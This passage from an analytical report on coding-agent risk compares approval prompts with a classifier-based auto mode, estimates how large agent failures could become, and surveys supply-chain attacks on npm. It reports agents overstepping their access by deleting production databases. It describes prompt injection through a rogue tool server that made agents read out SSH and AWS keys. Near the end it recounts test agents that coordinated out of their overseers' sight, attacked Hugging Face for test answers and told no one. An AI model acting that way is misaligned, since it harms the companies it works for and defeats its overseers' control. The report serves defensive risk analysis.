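| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The rows come from different replications, so the table doesn't give a strict ranking, but it suggests that the details of a check matter a great deal. In one replication, an attacker changed a tool after the user had approved it. When the approval applied to the tool's name, the agents did harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, and the system checked that fingerprint at every call, the agents did harm in none of 16 sessions.

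Requiring a simulated user to approve actions prevented all the harm, but it also reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.6-luna finished, from 40% (94 of 234) without any safeguard to 26% (7 of 27). Real people are much worse reviewers than this simulated user, who approved an action only if the task had asked for it and never grew tired or misread a command.

### People and classifiers as reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared how often people and auto mode stopped dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a practice environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

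The testers added little to what the classifier caught. They refused only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The share of dangerous commands they refused also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Developers would probably be more careful with their own live systems than the testers were in a practice environment. The commands were also easier to recognise as dangerous than many that have caused real accidents. The Prisma command, for example, looked harmless, and a classifier might miss it as easily as a person would. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode interrupts safe work.

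Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

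These percentages don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong, because the comparison included only sessions already flagged as suspicious. They could also differ for reasons unrelated to safety. If the flagging system picked out more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented nothing. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups probably did different work. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

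Anthropic made both comparisons and used them to justify a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. If a project's instructions tell the agent to download a helper package before running the tests, and that package is malicious, he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect the user.

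In an outside test, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and telling Anthropic which ones worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so Anthropic hadn't just patched known cases. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so 7% is a poor estimate of what the classifier misses in normal use.

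### How much growth would cancel the gain

An increase in dangerous commands can offset a lower failure rate. In the tester study, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past the testers and 116 got past auto mode. At those rates, if agents issued about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands, the number getting past auto mode would match the number that got past the testers.

The answer depends on what auto mode replaces:

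| Earlier reviewer | Dangerous commands that get through, per 1,000 | Growth that would cancel the gain from auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the user bypassed all checks | 1,000 | 9.1 times |
| A reviewer like the paid testers | 864 | 7.8 times |
| A careful reviewer who catches half | 500 | 4.5 times |
| Auto mode | 110 | – |

Growth on this scale could come from new users, from users who run several agents at once, or from longer runs. Auto mode encourages some of it, since agents can work for hours without waiting for approval. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. An increase of that size would offset only a small part of the gain, so the overall growth in use matters more.

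The gains from better models and better review multiply. If a new model issued half as many dangerous commands per session, the number of sessions would have to grow almost 16-fold to cancel the gain over the testers. This assumes that the classifier still catches 89% of the remaining dangerous commands. It may catch a smaller share, because a better model will probably stop making the obvious mistakes first, leaving mistakes more like the Prisma command.

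Limits on access don't weaken with repeated attempts. If a database blocks every deletion from the agent's account, it will block the thousandth attempt as reliably as the first, as long as the agent can't find another account to use. Willison drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's results and wants to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

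## How large could a failure become?

No recorded failure of a coding agent has come close to a catastrophe as California law defines one. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

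Strictly, the act defines "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm on this scale. A frontier model is one whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
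- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

An agent that used a valid login to delete the wrong database might not fit any of these descriptions, even if the loss passed $1 billion. PocketOS is a borderline case, because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task and the statute doesn't define "cyberattack". But the two figures are still a convenient measure of a failure's size, whatever the agent did.

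By that measure the deletions are tiny. Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of them, and few have a published cost. The mistaken cryptocurrency transfer, an agent accident that does have one, lost $441,000. A single incident would have to be about 2,270 times as large to reach $1 billion. Even if PocketOS had lost everything it had, the loss would have been far below that.

### What has kept the losses small

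The agents in these cases had broad access, but mostly within one small organisation. The main exception is the outage involving Kiro, which by Amazon's account stayed within one region. AWS keeps its regions largely separate so that a fault in one doesn't spread, which limits the damage from an agent's mistake as well as an engineer's.

Backups survived in the best-documented cases, though often not the ones the victims were counting on. For both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the hosting company kept the surviving backup where the agent could not reach it with the customer's credentials. A firm that runs its own servers has no hosting company to keep such a copy. An agent with administrator rights at the hosting company might be able to delete those copies too.

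The victims also found out quickly. Gradual damage could be worse. Suppose an agent changes a billing system so that it miscalculates a few customers' balances, and nobody notices for 90 days. If the company keeps its backups for 30 days, every backup will contain wrong balances by then.

Finally, each accident hit one firm and, in PocketOS's case, its limited group of customers. A billion-dollar loss would probably require a much larger victim or thousands of small ones at once.

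None of this rules out large mistakes by agents. The request that deleted PocketOS's database would have been much the same if the volume had belonged to a bank.

### Whether small accidents forecast large ones

Many people treat the deletions as a warning of something bigger. The best-known form of this idea in workplace safety is the accident triangle. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none.

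Safety managers concluded from this that the ratio is fairly stable, so the number of large accidents can be estimated by counting the small ones. They also concluded that accidents of all sizes have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones.

Later work casts doubt on Heinrich's ratio. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports in 1969 and found 10 minor injuries for each serious one, where Heinrich had 29. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, reported that nobody could find Heinrich's original records. Heinrich's "major" accidents were also injuries to workers, not explosions that killed dozens of people. Extending his ratio from deleted databases to a catastrophe would mean adding several levels to the triangle with no data for any of them.

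The claim about shared causes did not hold in some well-known disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as evidence that its refineries were safe. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, which killed 11, managers were visiting the rig partly to celebrate seven years without a lost-time accident. Firms can reduce falls and hand injuries without addressing the risk of a blowout.

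A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Bellamy (2015) analysed thousands of Dutch workplace accidents and found that minor accidents are informative about severe ones if both involve the same hazard. A company can learn something about fatal falls from small falls off ladders, but not about explosions.

For coding agents, this means deleted databases are decent evidence about larger deletions with the same cause. An agent that mistakes production for staging at a small company could make the same mistake at a hospital. The deletions are much weaker evidence about an agent helping someone make a weapon or copying its own weights, because those failures would have other causes. A company could also repeat BP's error. If it stopped every accidental deletion, its incident count would fall, but a single token might still control both its production systems and its backups.

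### Heavy-tailed losses

Cyber insurers worry less about the ratio of small incidents to large ones than about how quickly large losses become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution they become rare slowly, so a few events can account for most of the total damage. The standard example is a power law. For losses x above some minimum m,

Pr(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are a tenth as common when α is 1 and about a fifth as common when it is 0.7.

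The table gives the chance that a loss caused by an agent exceeds $1 billion, given that it exceeds $100,000. This chance depends heavily on the choice of distribution. The last row uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, with a median loss of $10,000 and one loss in ten above $100,000.

| Distribution of losses | Chance of exceeding $1 billion |
|---|---|
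| Power law, α = 0.7 | 1 in 630 |
| Power law, α = 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 1 in 1 million |
| Log-normal | About 1 in 1.3 billion |

Evidence suggests that the sizes of cyber incidents are heavy-tailed, but researchers disagree about how heavy the tail is. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records lost per breach followed a power law with α of about 0.7. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution described the sizes of more than 2,000 US breaches well. Both studies counted records, which are only loosely related to financial losses. The most famous extreme case by financial loss is NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in 2017. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

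For deleted databases, a heavy-tailed model with an upper limit probably fits better than the triangle. The damage depends mainly on what the credential gives access to, which varies far more than the mistakes do. The sizes of American companies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If agents made the same error at the same rate in companies of every size, the losses would follow roughly the same distribution.

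The real tail of losses should be thinner, partly because large companies usually protect their data better, with separate backup accounts and staff who review changes. The damage from a deletion at one company is also roughly limited to what that company and its customers have to lose, which for a firm like PocketOS is well below $1 billion.

The record is too small to settle the question. Even if all 72 real-world harms in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues had cost more than $100,000, which is a generous assumption, the heaviest tail in the table would give an 89% chance that none of them reached $1 billion. Under the log-normal distribution, the chance would be almost 100%. The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore likely under both distributions, and is only weak evidence for one over the other.

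### Malicious packages and shared software

Some of the largest losses in computing have come from software that many organisations share. The NotPetya attack began with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Mistakes can spread the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest American firms alone at $5.4 billion. An ordinary operations failure has therefore already exceeded the financial threshold in SB 53, with no AI involved.

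Coding agents also share a lot of software. They install packages (ready-made pieces of code) from public registries, the largest of which is npm, for JavaScript. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool that developers were downloading from npm 4.6 million times a week. The malware used command-line AI tools already on the victim's machine, including Claude and Gemini, to look for secrets (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*).

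The malicious versions were available for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025). Ganesan reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 developers' machines, though the second number may instead count the online repositories where the malware left the stolen data. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 137,000 would have occurred in those five hours. Most presumably fetched older, safe versions, so the attack reached only a small part of Nx's users.

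The coding agents probably made a modest difference to this attack, and the credentials on the machines mattered more. The malware was already running under the developer's account and could have searched the files itself. An agent made the search more flexible, because the attackers could describe what they wanted in English instead of listing every place to look.

A single set of stolen keys can give attackers control of a company's production systems. SC Media reports that a group used keys from the Nx attack to get into a company's GitHub account and then its AWS systems. The group then terminated production servers and databases. Google Cloud researchers who investigated found that the group had gained full administrator rights in less than 72 hours. This was worse for the company than most of the accidental deletions, because the group was also looking for data to expose.

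It still involved only one company. The malware could collect credentials from a thousand machines at once, but the attackers then needed skilled labour to work out what each credential opened. Coding agents could do much of this work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The campaign was misuse rather than an accident, because people chose the targets and misled the model about the purpose.

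Attacks on software packages became faster and more automatic in 2026. The most important was probably Mini Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading piece of malware, in May. Security Affairs' *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* reports that it searched more than 100 places for credentials and used them to infect other packages by the same maintainers. It passed through the projects' own release systems, so the infected packages carried valid certificates of origin. It also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code so that it would run again later.

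In one hour that month, attackers published 639 malicious versions of a single family of packages, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. The worm reached two machines belonging to OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it lost some credentials but found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. The limited damage at a leading AI company is some evidence that internal barriers work, though the attackers may not have had time to use what they took.

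A smaller campaign that year, SANDWORM_MODE, was closer in method to the Nx attack. CyberInsider counts at least 19 malicious packages, some with names imitating Claude Code and OpenClaw. According to Endor Labs, the malware added a rogue tool server to coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The server used prompt injection to make the agent find and read out the developer's SSH keys and AWS credentials during what looked like normal work.

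A coding agent can also be the infected package. In February 2026 attackers stole the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline, a coding assistant. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that a malicious update would run on the machine of every developer who had set the tool to update automatically. Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions could also publish the production version, another case of credentials that gave more access than their task required.

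Defenders have become faster as well. When attackers published a malicious release of a package from Tensorlake, a company that runs AI agents in isolated environments, researchers noticed it in about 11 minutes. The package usually had 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). But the worm behind the release could wipe a victim's home folder if someone revoked a stolen token, so a careful response might have triggered the damage. Speed also doesn't help if a check fails. In September ITPro reported that npm's new scanner had let through a file identical to one from the May attacks. An August variant infected more than 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

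### When different agents fail together

An attack on a package spreads further if it fools every agent that encounters it. Wang and colleagues tested this with 13 replications in which a tool, package or server was malicious from the start or changed after the user had approved it. The five models did harm in 49% to 73% of incident sessions and in none of the control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, ran the installer in all three of its sessions with a malicious add-on. No other cause the researchers tested produced as much harm.

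These rates overstate how badly the models judged the situation. In two of the replications, a malicious mail server copied every message, so an agent did harm by sending any email. A person who had installed the same server would have caused the same harm by sending an email. But the cause matters less than the outcome for how large a failure could become, and agents from four competing companies often failed in the same place in these replications.

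The same pattern appeared across all 108 replications. All five models did harm in 18 of them, and none did in 51. If each model had failed in 40% of the replications and their failures were unrelated, we would expect all five to fail together in only about one. Using several vendors' models therefore protects a company less than it might hope, because the models tend to fail in the same situations.

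Agents that share a flaw may still fail at different times. Suppose a new model release wipes the database in one of every 10,000 sessions that use a common setup, and developers run 100,000 such sessions a day. That would cause ten losses a day, or 70 if the vendor took a week to notice and fix the problem. At $100,000 each, those 70 losses would total $7 million. Losses would have to continue at that rate for almost three years to reach the $1 billion threshold. For accidental deletions to approach it, something would have to synchronise them, such as a bad update that every agent receives in the same hour.

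It's also unclear whether the law would add such losses together. SB 53 requires the damage to arise from a "single incident" but doesn't specify whether 70 deletions with one underlying cause would count as one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hard cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. An investigation by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of the agents had made contact on an unauthorised message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files (METR, 2026). About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face in search of the test answers.

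The group was well organised. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that started the board passed its work to a successor when its computing budget ran low, and the successor assigned jobs to the others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the group. Many acknowledged in writing that attacking a real company was outside their assignment, and most of those carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it".

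That reason affects how large a failure can become. If each agent had decided alone, only some would have attacked, and each of those would have had to work out how. On the board, agents could see that others were already attacking and could use what they had learned. None of the 1,200 agents told OpenAI, and investigators found only a handful that considered it.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts, and checked that its published software was clean. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

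The attack was much closer than the deletions to the conduct that SB 53 describes, because agents that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful oversight. The harm was nowhere near the threshold, partly because the agents were looking for test answers and didn't need to destroy anything to get them. One agent also avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", although it kept using the access it had gained. The harm was therefore limited partly by what the agents were trying to do and what they chose not to do, which is a less dependable safeguard than a separate backup account. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so altered files there could have spread much as the infected npm packages did.

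This may apply only partly to the coding agents that people use every day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The agents had been told to hack, and some had a task that was impossible to complete honestly. Developers rarely give a coding agent an assignment like that. The published account is also incomplete. The outside investigators spent six days on a narrow part of the evidence and relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents sometimes missed things or got them wrong.

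However, some of the behaviour isn't limited to the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Codex users also run, was one of the models involved. Wang and colleagues reproduced the first step, the use of an unassigned message board, with 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model. Half of the copies couldn't finish their task because another agent had been given a key they needed. A line in a configuration file mentioned the board, and no rule forbade using it. Of these 35 agents, 11 posted a request, the first about a minute after the run began. When the same line listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted.

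In another run the prompt did forbid messages to other agents, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. But that prompt also had a new sentence about scoring that might have encouraged the agents to post, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

The attempts at cooperation failed. None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board in any of the runs, so none of them shared a key. Models like this one seem ready to ask each other for help, but organising 700 agents would take much more than that.

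Coding agents at different companies normally have no shared channel through which to communicate. The risk is greater inside one organisation that runs hundreds of agents on the same servers, with a shared package store, shared files and broad credentials. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping shared services out of the sandboxes where developers test agents, and the same precaution would make sense for the agents a company uses in its own work.
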